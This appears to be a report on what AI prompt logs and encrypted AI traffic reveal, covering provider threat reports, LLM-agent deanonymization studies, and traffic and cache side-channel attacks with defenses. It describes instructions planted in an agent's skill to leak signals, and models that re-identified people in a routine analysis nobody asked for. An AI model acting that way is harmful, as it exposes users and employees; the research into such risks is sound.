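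The same publication describes a romance-scam business, very likely in Cambodia, whose managers asked ChatGPT to produce daily reports naming each victim, the staff assigned to the case and the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final "kill". Other prompts tracked the performance of departments called Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The prompts suggested income of thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify that figure.

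Work reports appear again in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). China-linked accounts asked ChatGPT to write and edit reports that revealed how the operators thought about avoiding detection. A log reader who finds such a report can skip most of the work described in the previous section. If a Brackwell manager asks a model to tidy up the weekly update on the Tarnbrook purchase, the reader can learn of the purchase without connecting a lawyer's question with a database engineer's. These cases are strong evidence that people write secrets into prompts, but much weaker evidence that a reader can piece together a secret nobody wrote down. The Social Research Center's payroll comes closest to showing such inference, because OpenAI had to infer who was in charge.

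### Names, approvals and intended readers

Users who hide their network address can still reveal who they are in their prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes three Iranian accounts whose users got around a block on access from Iran with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They repeatedly named their institutions, roles and locations in their conversations. Their documents also had official branding in the footers, and Anthropic corroborated some of the users' identities with public sources.

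Files from another operation, which Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group, showed that correctors passed material to managers and a committee approved it. Users also repeatedly wrote "per our contract". Anthropic thought the operation was probably directed centrally but couldn't verify how much control the leadership had. In a third case, a standing instruction file named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE officials with high confidence but couldn't confirm that the reports and testimony it produced had reached their intended audiences.

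### How far these cases can be trusted

Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Talos likewise presents about ten cases from what it calls a significant corpus. These publications show that some logs reveal a great deal, but not what share of logs do, because a log full of vague questions and abandoned ideas would make a poor case study.

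The investigators also had reasons to be suspicious before they read closely. Providers monitor for abuse and look harder at accounts that stand out, and Anthropic found one Kenyan campaign by following a tip from OpenAI. The same clue leads to a firmer conclusion when an account is already suspect. Suppose someone running a covert campaign is 20 times more likely than any other user to write a certain prompt. If the investigator already thinks there is a 50% chance that the account belongs to such a campaign, the prompt raises that to 95%. If the account is picked at random from a population in which 1% of users run such campaigns, the prompt raises the probability to only 17%.

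The companies also don't report how often an investigator built a convincing story from someone's prompts and later found it was wrong, so outsiders can't calculate the precision of investigators' readings. They can't calculate recall either, because nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed.

The readers also had evidence beyond the prompts. Talos had the hackers' tools and output files, while OpenAI and Anthropic had account data and could search the web for matching posts. Someone who stole only the text of Brackwell's log would find it harder to tell a real plan from a discarded one, though a rival pump manufacturer would know the industry and might need less of this extra evidence.

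OpenAI notes that the people it investigates use different AI models for different tasks, so even a correct reading of one provider's logs can miss much of an operation.

However, the people in these cases had strong reasons to be discreet, and many still wrote down their employers, targets and results. Brackwell's staff have less to fear from their AI provider and may be more open with it. Testing this would require giving readers the logs of ordinary companies, only some of which had a secret project, and counting how often the readers reported a project at a company that had none.

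## Does removing names protect the people and projects in a log?

Companies often strip names from logs before sharing them or storing them long-term. If Brackwell did this to Mara Lind's entry, it would delete the account, the network address and the "mlind" in the file path. The entry would still show that someone with access to price data is working on a bid for Tarnbrook Valves.

*Re-identification* means linking a record stripped of names to the person or organization it came from. *Attribute inference* means deducing an unstated fact about an author, such as role or location, from what they wrote. A reader may work out that Lind's prompts came from a price analyst without learning Lind's name. But a few inferred facts together may fit only one person.

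Both problems are older than language models. In 2006 AOL published its users' search histories with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one user from her searches. Two years later, Narayanan and Shmatikov linked Netflix customers' supposedly anonymous film ratings to public profiles on IMDb.

Identifying people this way used to take experts, custom software or a lot of patience. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated both cases with AI agents given only general instructions. In the Netflix test, an agent received two of a customer's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered, and had to find that customer among 1,000. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, Claude 4.5 53%, and the 2008 method between 56% and 60%. With four ratings, the 2008 method already exceeded 90%, so the agents' main advantage was that nobody had to design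 a matching method for them.

For the AOL test, Ko and colleagues chose 40 search histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, and left out people who had searched for their own names. An agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public records. Because the histories were selected this way, 10 in 40 is a poor estimate of how many search users in general could be identified.

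### Matching people by what they write

Prompts are ordinary text and don't fit into a table the way film ratings do. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that works on such text. A model first summarizes each person's posts into a profile. Software then converts the profiles into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and picks out the nearest candidates. Other models compare those candidates in detail and give each match a confidence score, so the attacker can discard weak matches.

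The main test was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. Recall was about 55% at 90% precision, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method. The paper's summary reports a best result of 68% recall at 90% precision, which came from running this test with only 1,000 candidates.

In another test, agents searched the open web for the people behind 338 Hacker News profiles and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, again at 90% precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

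All these people had publicly linked their forum accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed the links for the test. People who link their accounts this way are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. The amount of text also matters. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different forums, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

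In most of the tests, every person also had a true match among the candidates. Someone holding a stolen log can't count on that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

*Precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)*

Here *π* is the share of authors who are on the attacker's list of candidates. *T* is the share of those listed authors whom the attacker names correctly, and *W* is the share whom the attacker names wrongly. *F* is the share of unlisted authors to whom the attacker gives a name anyway. Suppose *T* is 50% and the two error rates are 5% each:

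| Authors who are on the list | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |

An attacker can restore the precision by keeping only the highest-confidence matches, but then misses more of the true matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one author in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of the authors who had one, at 90% precision.

### The interviews that Anthropic redacted

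In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI had asked professionals how they use AI at work. The company had redacted some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. An agent with web search linked six of the 24 to specific publications, taking about four minutes and costing less than $0.50 per interview. This didn't always identify the interviewee, because a paper can have many authors, but some of the publications were theses with a single author.

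The interviewing AI's follow-up questions contributed to the problem by drawing out details that the scientists hadn't offered at first. A chatbot that asks an employee for more context could bring similar details into a prompt log.

Li reported the findings to Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

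Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. They judged that they had found nine, and two more names looked wrong. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) covered all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced 124 confident results, but in 60 of them the model had only found the published dataset. After repeated runs, 43 matches remained, or 3.4% of the interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so none of these counts can be verified independently.

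Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked 15 combinations of model and settings to identify the speakers. The five best correctly identified the speaker in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models did so in 15% to 28% without web search, using what they had learned in training.

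The models' success at identifying people depended heavily on how much of a person's work is public. When only confident answers are counted, the models identified professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%. The best configuration identified 43 of 101 chief executives and founders.

Wen and Li then used a standard tool to mask any remaining names of people, places and organizations in 143 interviews. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a number of years. Every speaker in this sample had already been identified by at least one model and had chosen to publicize themselves, so the 85.3% can't be applied to an average employee. The 3.4% from the real interviews is probably a better guide to how many people an outsider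 can find this way, though it may be too low.

### Can a provider recognize a customer who goes anonymous?

Suppose Lind stops using the Brackwell account and sends prompts through an anonymizing service like DuckDuckGo's. The model company still has months of earlier conversations under Lind's name. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could use such a history to identify the person sending anonymous prompts.

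The anonymizing service is assumed to be trustworthy and to remove or disguise all metadata, including timing. The provider answers every request properly but tries to work out who sent it. Only some anonymous users have a history with the provider under their own names, so the provider has to decide whether the sender is one of them before it picks a name.

The study used two collections of real prompts. WildChat supplied 172,509 conversations with OpenAI models from about 25,000 users. SWE-Chat supplied 3,989 conversations between 146 developers and coding agents, mainly Claude Code. The study attributed each coding session to a GitHub username or, if there was none, to a code repository, as long as that repository didn't have several known users. Pham and colleagues deleted usernames, repository names, file paths and web addresses from the coding prompts so that the provider couldn't read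 the username or repository directly from the text.

The researchers treated the oldest three-quarters of each collection as the provider's named records and the newest quarter as anonymous. In the basic attack, the provider compared the embedding of each anonymous conversation with those of the named ones and chose the author of the closest match. If no match was close enough, the provider left the conversation unnamed.

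When the provider had recent records to compare against, it correctly identified at least one conversation for about 50% to 75% of the SWE-Chat users it knew and up to about 10% of the WildChat users it knew. Random guessing would have done this for less than 5% of those users in SWE-Chat and less than 1% in WildChat. At these settings, the provider also wrongly attached a known person's name to at least one conversation from 10% of the users it didn't know.

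The measure counts people rather than conversations, which makes a modest attack look strong. If each of a developer's 20 anonymous conversations had an independent 5% chance of being recognized, the provider would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of recognizing at least one. Still, one recognized conversation may be enough to expose someone trying to hide. The measure also omits an important kind of error, conversations that the provider assigns to the wrong known user.

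The coding result comes from only about 30 known users, so it represents some 15 to 23 people, but it is still the best evidence available on the prompts that coding agents collect. The gap between the two collections may be partly due to size, since the provider had far more WildChat users to choose from and fewer conversations from each. The attack was less successful with older records. Adding more records didn't reliably help, because it also added more candidates.

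Pham and colleagues also had the provider group anonymous conversations by author without naming anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, standard methods scored roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and simple baselines scored 0.1 to 0.3. A provider that recognized the author of one conversation could then guess that the same person wrote the rest of the group, but this guess would often be wrong because the groups mixed conversations by different authors.

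They tried four defenses:

- StyleRemix rewrites every prompt in the same formal style.
- OpenAnonymity's scrubber replaces the names of people, organizations, projects and places with placeholders, and removes quirks such as emojis and catchphrases.
- PromptEmbad, the researchers' own invention, adds a message meant to convince the embedding model that the conversation is about something else.
- DP-MLM replaces words at random, within a mathematical limit on how much the result can reveal.

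None of the defenses meaningfully reduced the share of users the provider could recognize. PromptEmbad disrupted the grouping of conversations most, but a provider could look for the added message. DP-MLM made the coding conversations unintelligible, but the provider still recognized 40% to 50% of the users.

A defense fails if the provider recognizes even one conversation. Changing the writing style also doesn't hide the subject matter. A developer who works on the same unusual software in spring and autumn will ask about the same things both times, however the questions are worded.

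Identifying a user is harder for an outsider who has no named prompts to compare with. Ko and colleagues masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations, picked from 1,916 because they contained personal details, and gave them to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named one person. The researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from their own group and had at most 12 possible users.

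### Facts about an author without a name

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated for research. They removed messages in which people stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, to infer each person's country, gender and age group.

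The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). They are averaged across groups, weighted by group size. A perfect score is 1.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional statistical model | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For half of the people whose country or gender the model identified correctly, it needed no more than the first 5% of their history. Age was much harder to identify, and the language model was barely better than the conventional one.

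Country was sometimes easy to infer, since Portuguese points to Brazil among the four countries studied. Place names may also have helped. Zaman and Garimella describe removing them, but judging by their methods section, they appear to have used the list of names only for a separate count of what people disclose. A newer model might do better on all three attributes.

The model associated technical questions with men and misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men. It associated technical skill and fluent English with Americans and Britons, and failed to identify the nationality of about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis. It didn't correctly identify the age of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over, partly because it associated current interests with youth. Someone who relied on such a model to read logs would be most accurate about people who fit its stereotypes.

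### Why anyone would want to identify one employee

A rival that reads Brackwell's log with the names removed may still learn about the bid for Tarnbrook. If it also has a name, it learns whom to approach. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could identify important employees and decision makers, build rapport with them online and later exploit it.

Intelligence services look for recruits who have access and a motive. A log can show access, because employees ask about the systems and projects they work on, and it may also show a motive. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in their full collection. Of the messages with personal information, 25% concerned jobs or education, 12% mood or personality, and 6% money. If an engineer asks about consolidating debts and then about getting out of an employment contract, a recruiter who reads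 the log can tell what to offer.

The same material can be used for blackmail. Scientific American's *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article, argues that companion chatbots may particularly attract people with security clearances, who can't discuss the strain of their work with friends or family. It warns that they could reveal secrets without meaning to, or send intimate material that someone could use against them. Neither the article nor the studies in this section give an example of a spy using a chat log this way. The article is about apps for friendship and romance, but employees also put private matters into general-purpose assistants. Ko and colleagues point out that once an old search history is linked to a name, its questions about illness, lawsuits and family crises become part of that person's biography.

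A log also helps an attacker deceive people. An email to Lind about the failed price export, sent the next morning in the name of the database team, would be far more convincing than a generic request to reset a password. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents researched people online and wrote deceptive emails to them. People clicked the links in these emails about as often as links in emails written by human experts. The agents used public information, and a prompt log would probably give them better material.

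### When the answer is wrong

A wrong name can do as much harm as a right one. In AgentDoxx, when the true name appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, it named a specific, unrelated person in 82% of cases. For the six best-calibrated configurations that could search the web, only 18% to 45% of the names they proposed were correct. Keeping only the confident answers raised this to between 89% and 97%, so a careful attacker can avoid most of the errors, but a hurried manager looking for the author of an embarrassing prompt may accept a wrong name.

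Pham and colleagues' 10% error rate could also harm people who are wrongly identified. If 100 people with no history at a provider used its anonymous service, the provider would, at that setting, attribute at least one conversation from about ten of them to customers it already knows. If someone asked in one of those conversations how to copy a client list before resigning, a customer who didn't write it could come under suspicion.

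The software can also draw wrong conclusions about companies. In one of Al Ameen's tests on invented firms, it found a statement that salary letters were going to "around 400 of the team" and reported a headcount of 400, when the firm had 450 employees. In another, it mistook the size of one team for that of the whole company. An investor or a rival could act on such a number, and the company would have no chance to correct it.

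A model may also identify people when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Only one person appeared in both. The researchers asked for a routine analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the person in 77% of cases on average, and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% and zero. So if a Brackwell analyst asked a model to compare a masked prompt log with the staff directory, perhaps to plan training, the answer might name people in the log.

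### From people to teams and projects

None of these studies tried to identify a company from its employees' prompts. When employees use a company account, the provider already knows the company, and removing their names hides only which employee wrote each prompt. Whether prompts can identify a company matters for logs that a thief steals or a researcher publishes, and for prompts sent through an anonymous service.

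A company may be easier to identify than a person because it leaves more text. Suppose a masked log shows that the company makes pumps, has just changed payroll suppliers and buys castings from Poland. If one manufacturer in 100 fits the first description, one in 20 the second and one in 10 the third, and the three are unrelated, only one in 20,000 fits them all. Wen and Li's first pass through the real interviews provides a little direct evidence. Three of the confident results named a business or organization instead of a person, although the researchers didn't follow up on them.

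Pham and colleagues' coding sessions are the closest thing to a test of whether removing names protects projects. Most developers probably worked on the same software throughout, so the provider may have been recognizing the software as much as the person. At Brackwell, ten engineers who share a codebase would ask similar questions, which would make them harder to tell apart but might make the team easier to recognize. The study left out shared repositories for which it had no usernames, and it didn't measure how often the provider confused teammates.

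A research group's subject matter also exposes it. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote anonymized papers when the reader already had a few candidates in mind. The models' first choice was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. Short, scattered prompts about a project would probably be harder to trace than a scientific paper, which describes the project at length and in polished form.

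A secret project has a protection that a published paper lacks because there is no public record to match it with, but this protection can end when the project becomes public. Li rejected one match because the scientist's project still seemed to be under review, and noted that it might become identifiable once the paper appeared. Likewise, a masked log about an unnamed valve company may mean little to an outsider until Brackwell announces that it is buying Tarnbrook. After that, anyone who kept a copy could work out whose log it was and read what Brackwell's negotiators had been prepared to pay.

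## What can an observer learn from encrypted AI traffic?

Unlike the readers in the previous sections, a network observer doesn't have the text of the prompts. Suppose Mara Lind is working from a hotel, and someone on the same wireless network records everything the laptop sends and receives. The laptop connects to the AI provider through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for websites, so the recording shows the size, direction and arrival time of every packet but not the text. *Traffic analysis* means inferring activity from these details without decrypting anything. An internet carrier could make the same recording for thousands of customers at once.

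With little analysis, the observer can see which company's servers Lind uses, how often and at what hours. If the agent opens web pages from the laptop, the observer may also see the names of the sites. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes an earlier attack that guessed prompts from the sites an agent visited, as long as the user had no VPN to hide them. A visit to Tarnbrook's website during an AI session would reveal the target's name, which the observer can't learn from packet sizes.

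### Why encryption leaves size and timing visible

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the rule for modern TLS:

*size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C*

The plaintext is the original data, the ciphertext is its encrypted form, and *C* is a small constant. McDonald and Bar Or don't consider this a flaw in the cryptography, since TLS hides a message's contents but not its length.

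The length of a whole document reveals little about it, but AI services usually *stream* their answers so that users can start reading before the answer is finished. The model produces one token at a time, and the server sends each token, or a few together, as soon as they are ready. A packet may therefore contain a single word.

The completion in Lind's log entry begins "The export failed because". If each word travels in its own packet and *C* is 100 bytes, the observer records packets of 103, 107, 107 and 108 bytes. Subtracting 100 gives lengths of 3, 7, 7 and 8, where each word after the first includes the space before it. "The server closed because" has the same lengths, so the observer has to guess which sentence is more likely, and language models are good at this.

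In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Several providers then began to disguise the lengths or send tokens in groups, and *SkillWatermark* describes the original attack as no longer effective. Later attacks combine sizes with timing.

Timing is informative because some text is easier for a model to produce. Many services use *speculative decoding*, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives in larger bursts. In a study whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, an observer who knew that the user had sent one of 50 prompts identified it 78% to 100% of the time, depending on which of four speculative decoding methods was used. When the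 model's answers varied more, the range was 24% to nearly 100%, compared with 2% for guessing.

### Looking for one topic

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could detect conversations about a single subject, the legality of money laundering. They had a model write 100 versions of the question and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercially available models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They also inserted random spaces so that no two requests were identical, because servers can answer a repeated request faster. Then they trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes and timings of the replies, and tested them on wordings the classifiers hadn't seen.

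The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the observer chooses the minimum score that raises an alarm. Raising this threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarizes the classifier's performance. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 100%. Random guessing has an AUPRC equal to the share of conversations on the target topic, which was about 46% here.

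McDonald and Bar Or report that 17 of the 28 models had an AUPRC above 98%. Their detailed results show 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%, but the difference matters little. The three Gemini models from Google scored 82% to 84%, and the two Nova models from Amazon scored 71% to 78%. Two of the Gemini models sent about 55 tokens at a time, which may have helped hide the topic. But one Nova model sent tokens one at a time and its topic was still among the hardest to identify, so grouping tokens can't be the whole explanation.

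The classifiers recognized something narrower than a topic. Most of the 100 prompts were rewordings of one question, and the answers probably resembled each other. A topic like acquisitions would be much more varied. At Brackwell it would include questions about turnover thresholds, pension rights and customer lists, whose answers have little in common. McDonald and Bar Or note that they haven't tried a wider set of questions. *SkillWatermark* goes further, claiming that such attacks depend directly on whether the prompt was in the training data. The classifiers did recognize new wordings, so the claim is too strong there, but it may well be right for new questions.

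### When the topic is rare

Almost half of the conversations in this experiment were on the target topic. On a real network the share would be tiny, so a larger proportion of alarms would be false. Suppose an observer records a million conversations, of which 100 are on the target topic. If the classifier has 99% recall and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the other conversations, it will flag 99 conversations correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly.

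| | On the topic | Not on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | About 1,000 |

The precision is 99 / 1,099, or about 9%. This means about ten of every eleven alarms are false, even though both of the classifier's error rates seem excellent.

McDonald and Bar Or accounted for this problem by projecting their results to a mix of 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic, the same ratio as in the example. For 17 models they projected 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall, which means the observer would find between one in 20 and one in five of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those models, projected precision stayed at 100% at 50% recall.

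The projection uses this formula, where *R* is recall and *F* is the false-alarm rate:

*Precision = R / (R + 10,000F)*

If *F* is zero, precision is 100% at any recall. But the published figures are consistent with a test set containing only about 2,340 unrelated conversations, so "100%" means there were no false alarms among those 2,340. A single false alarm would have cut the projected precision at 20% recall to about 4.5%. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, projected precision fell from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10% recall.

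By a common statistical rule, zero events in 2,340 trials are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.13%. The experiment therefore can't rule out the 0.1% false-alarm rate that made most alarms wrong in the example. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

An observer can get a higher share of correct alarms by watching only a group more likely to discuss the target topic. If one in 100 conversations in Brackwell's legal department is on that topic, the same classifier produces 99 correct alarms and about 10 false ones in 10,000 conversations, for a precision of 91%. Prior suspicion was so valuable to the investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic for the same reason.

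Waiting for repeated alarms also helps the observer. Suppose the million conversations come from 10,000 people with 100 each, and the 100 target conversations belong to ten of those people. An observer who acts only after three alarms for the same person will almost certainly catch all ten, along with one or two others. This assumes that false alarms fall at random, but a compliance officer who asks about banking rules every day might set off the classifier repeatedly. McDonald and Bar Or expect repeated observation, longer conversations and more training data to make real attacks stronger than theirs, but say that noisy real traffic could make them weaker.

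### Recovering the words

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text of whole conversations. Their attacker first sends thousands of questions to the application the victim uses, as any customer could, and records both the text and the traffic. A classifier trained on these recordings guesses the topic of the victim's conversation, and a search finds the recorded conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model on the attacker's own machine then writes a reply in the style of those conversations, using only words whose lengths fit the victim's packets.

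A second model generates prompts that could have led to that reply. The attacker sends each one to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and uses the best prompts to begin another round. Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran three rounds. They attacked 1,200 conversations for about $55 in fees, plus roughly 150 hours of computing on their own graphics processors.

An attack counted as successful if the recovered text was at least 50% similar to the original, averaged over the prompt and the reply, and 95% of attacks met that standard. However, the conversations came from two narrow collections, medical cases and contract clauses, and the medical prompts all followed a template. Before any reconstruction, the prompts retrieved from the attacker's own recordings already scored 0.943 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the victims' prompts. After reconstruction, the scores were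 between 0.937 and 0.962, depending on the application, so nearly all of the apparent success came from the template.

The contract clauses were a better test because they had less in common. The similarity of the prompts rose modestly, from 0.470 to between 0.540 and 0.580. None of the similarity measures scores names or amounts separately, so a reconstruction of Brackwell's offer for Tarnbrook could be 80% similar to the original and still have the wrong company and the wrong price.

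The study's survey of existing defenses is more useful to an organization than its success rate. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's own chatbots grouped tokens and padded packets to thousands of bytes, so they considered these chatbots fully defended and didn't attack them. But many companies use a chatbot that another firm has built on one of these providers' models. That chatbot may receive tokens from the provider in groups but send them to the user one at a time, which removes the protection between the chatbot and the user.

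A classifier choosing among ten topics correctly identified 92% of medical and 89% of legal conversations with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For traffic directly from OpenAI's programming interface (API), the figures were 73% and 81%. If Brackwell's lawyers use a specialist contract assistant, they need to ask its maker how it streams answers, because the model company's defenses may not protect those answers.

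### The pattern of an agent at work

A text answer produces a fairly even flow of packets. An agent's traffic is more distinctive because the agent uses tools. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), for example, the traffic recorded when one agent generated an image consisted of a short description, a wait and then a large burst of data.

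The study covered 50 popular "GPTs", customized versions of ChatGPT that users can share. The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each one, had software submit them through a browser, and trained a classifier called AgentPrint on the traffic. It identified the GPT in use with an F1 score of 0.866, a measure that combines precision and recall. The score was 0.848 when the traffic also included GPTs that the classifier had never seen.

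Both figures assume an observer close enough to the user to see everything the browser fetched, including material from other websites. With only the traffic to and from ChatGPT, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812. The researchers also left out GPTs that use no tools, and very short text answers, which would probably have been the hardest to tell apart. Unfamiliar GPTs contributed only 428 recordings, against 7,311 from familiar ones. An observer on a real network would more likely see mostly unfamiliar GPTs, and the base-rate problem would return.

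Zhang, Deng and colleagues then tried to infer people's occupations from the GPTs they used. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs well suited to AI, the correct occupational group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. For 49 real people, the rate was 69.1%, but the researchers surveyed them about which GPTs they would use at work and added the errors that AgentPrint would typically make, rather than recording their traffic.

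Thirty-three of the 49 were managers, technologists, or clerical and service workers. Always naming those three groups would have scored 67%, almost as much as the method did. The advantage was larger for the method's first guess, which was correct 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager".

The largest set of experiments is by Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions, and also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as coding, bargaining and contract analysis. The paper's summary gives higher accuracy figures than its detailed results do:

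| What the observer infers | Random guessing | Summary | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models is answering | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of six kinds of prompt the user sent | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Which of ten kinds of task a team of agents is doing | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

The number of team recordings also differs, from 2,838 in the summary to 3,970 in the description of the methods. The two parts may describe different versions of the data. The lower accuracy figures are safer to use because the paper explains how the researchers obtained them.

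All of these are *closed-world* results: the classifier chooses from a list of known answers that always includes the correct one. The models were also small, and although the title refers to cloud services, the researchers ran them on their own server. For the teams of agents, they recorded the traffic inside that machine. These conditions were much cleaner than an observer would find between Brackwell and a commercial provider, where other traffic, delays and the provider's defenses would interfere.

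Knowing the kind of prompt may not be very useful. The six kinds included summarization, code generation and mathematical reasoning, and a rival would learn little from finding out that someone at Brackwell had asked for code. The size of the request alone identified the kind of prompt 52% of the time, partly because some kinds were longer than others. Pouryousef and colleagues excluded this shortcut by basing their 67.4% figure on the replies alone.

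The results for teams of agents are more worrying, since contract analysis and bargaining are closer to what a rival wants to know about. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic identified the task 66.5% to 78% of the time. But the classifier relied partly on how the team was organized. When the researchers trained it on teams whose members all talked to each other and tested it on teams with a central planner, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An outsider who didn't know how Brackwell had set up its agents would have the same difficulty.

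Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can tell where each interaction begins and ends, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues assume that the user contacts one agent at a time. If all of Brackwell's requests leave through a shared gateway, an observer outside the company may not be able to separate them. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that the observer needs a recording point on the route and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and gets a probable answer that isn't tied to a particular user. Traffic analysis is easier for a company watching its own network, and *ANT* (2026) proposes using traffic patterns to oversee agents without reading their text.

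An attacker who can influence an agent may be able to create a recognizable traffic pattern rather than wait for one. *SkillWatermark* describes instructions, planted in an agent's add-on "skill", that make the agent produce traffic in a pattern the attacker has chosen. Anyone watching the network can then read that pattern as a signal.

### A timing leak between customers

Another kind of attack requires only an account with the same AI service, not access to the network. Before a model answers, it has to process the whole prompt. Servers can save the intermediate results in a *cache* and reuse them when another request begins with the same text, so the second answer starts sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that some systems identify saved results only by the text, not by who sent it. A fast answer can then reveal that another customer recently sent the same text.

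Suppose Brackwell's lawyers begin a request with "Draft an agreement for the purchase of", followed by a company's name. An attacker with an account on the same server could send that opening with different valve makers' names and see which answer starts fastest. The attacker must get everything before the name right, because the cache only matches text from the beginning. The cache also stores text in blocks, so the guess must fill a whole block. *Mirage* (2026) describes an attack called PromptPeek that recovers prompts by testing possible continuations this way.

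The remedy is to stop customers from sharing a cache. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) reports that commercial APIs now limit each cache to one organization, workspace or account. A salesperson at Brackwell might still be able to test what the company's legal department has been asking. Giving every user a separate cache would prevent that, but *Mirage* notes that the service would lose the savings from text that many users share, such as an application's standing instructions.

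A busy server makes the attack harder. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how the timing signal becomes unreliable when customers compete for capacity. *Where the Savings Go* describes how an attacker can partly avoid this problem by counting the server's processing steps instead of measuring time. Time spent in a queue doesn't affect the count, but another customer's request does if it arrives at the wrong moment.

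### What the defenses achieve and cost

McDonald and Bar Or measured three of the ways providers can disguise a stream. They chose GPT-4o mini for the tests because it was highly vulnerable and also resistant to the defenses. They tested padding on live traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud and simulated the other two defenses on traffic from OpenAI.

| Defense | How it works | AUPRC without and with it | Cost |
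|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5%, 92.9% | A little extra data |
| Batching | Sends five tokens together | 98.2%, 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Injected packets | Mixes in fake packets | 98.1%, 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| No streaming | Sends the finished answer all at once | Not measured | The user waits for the whole answer |

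Even a fall of three to five points can make a large difference when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini on Azure had an AUPRC of 93.4% without padding, slightly higher than with padding in the later test. Its projected precision in the 10,000-to-1 mix was only 2.3% at 10% recall. McDonald and Bar Or conclude that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, but that better techniques could bring it back.

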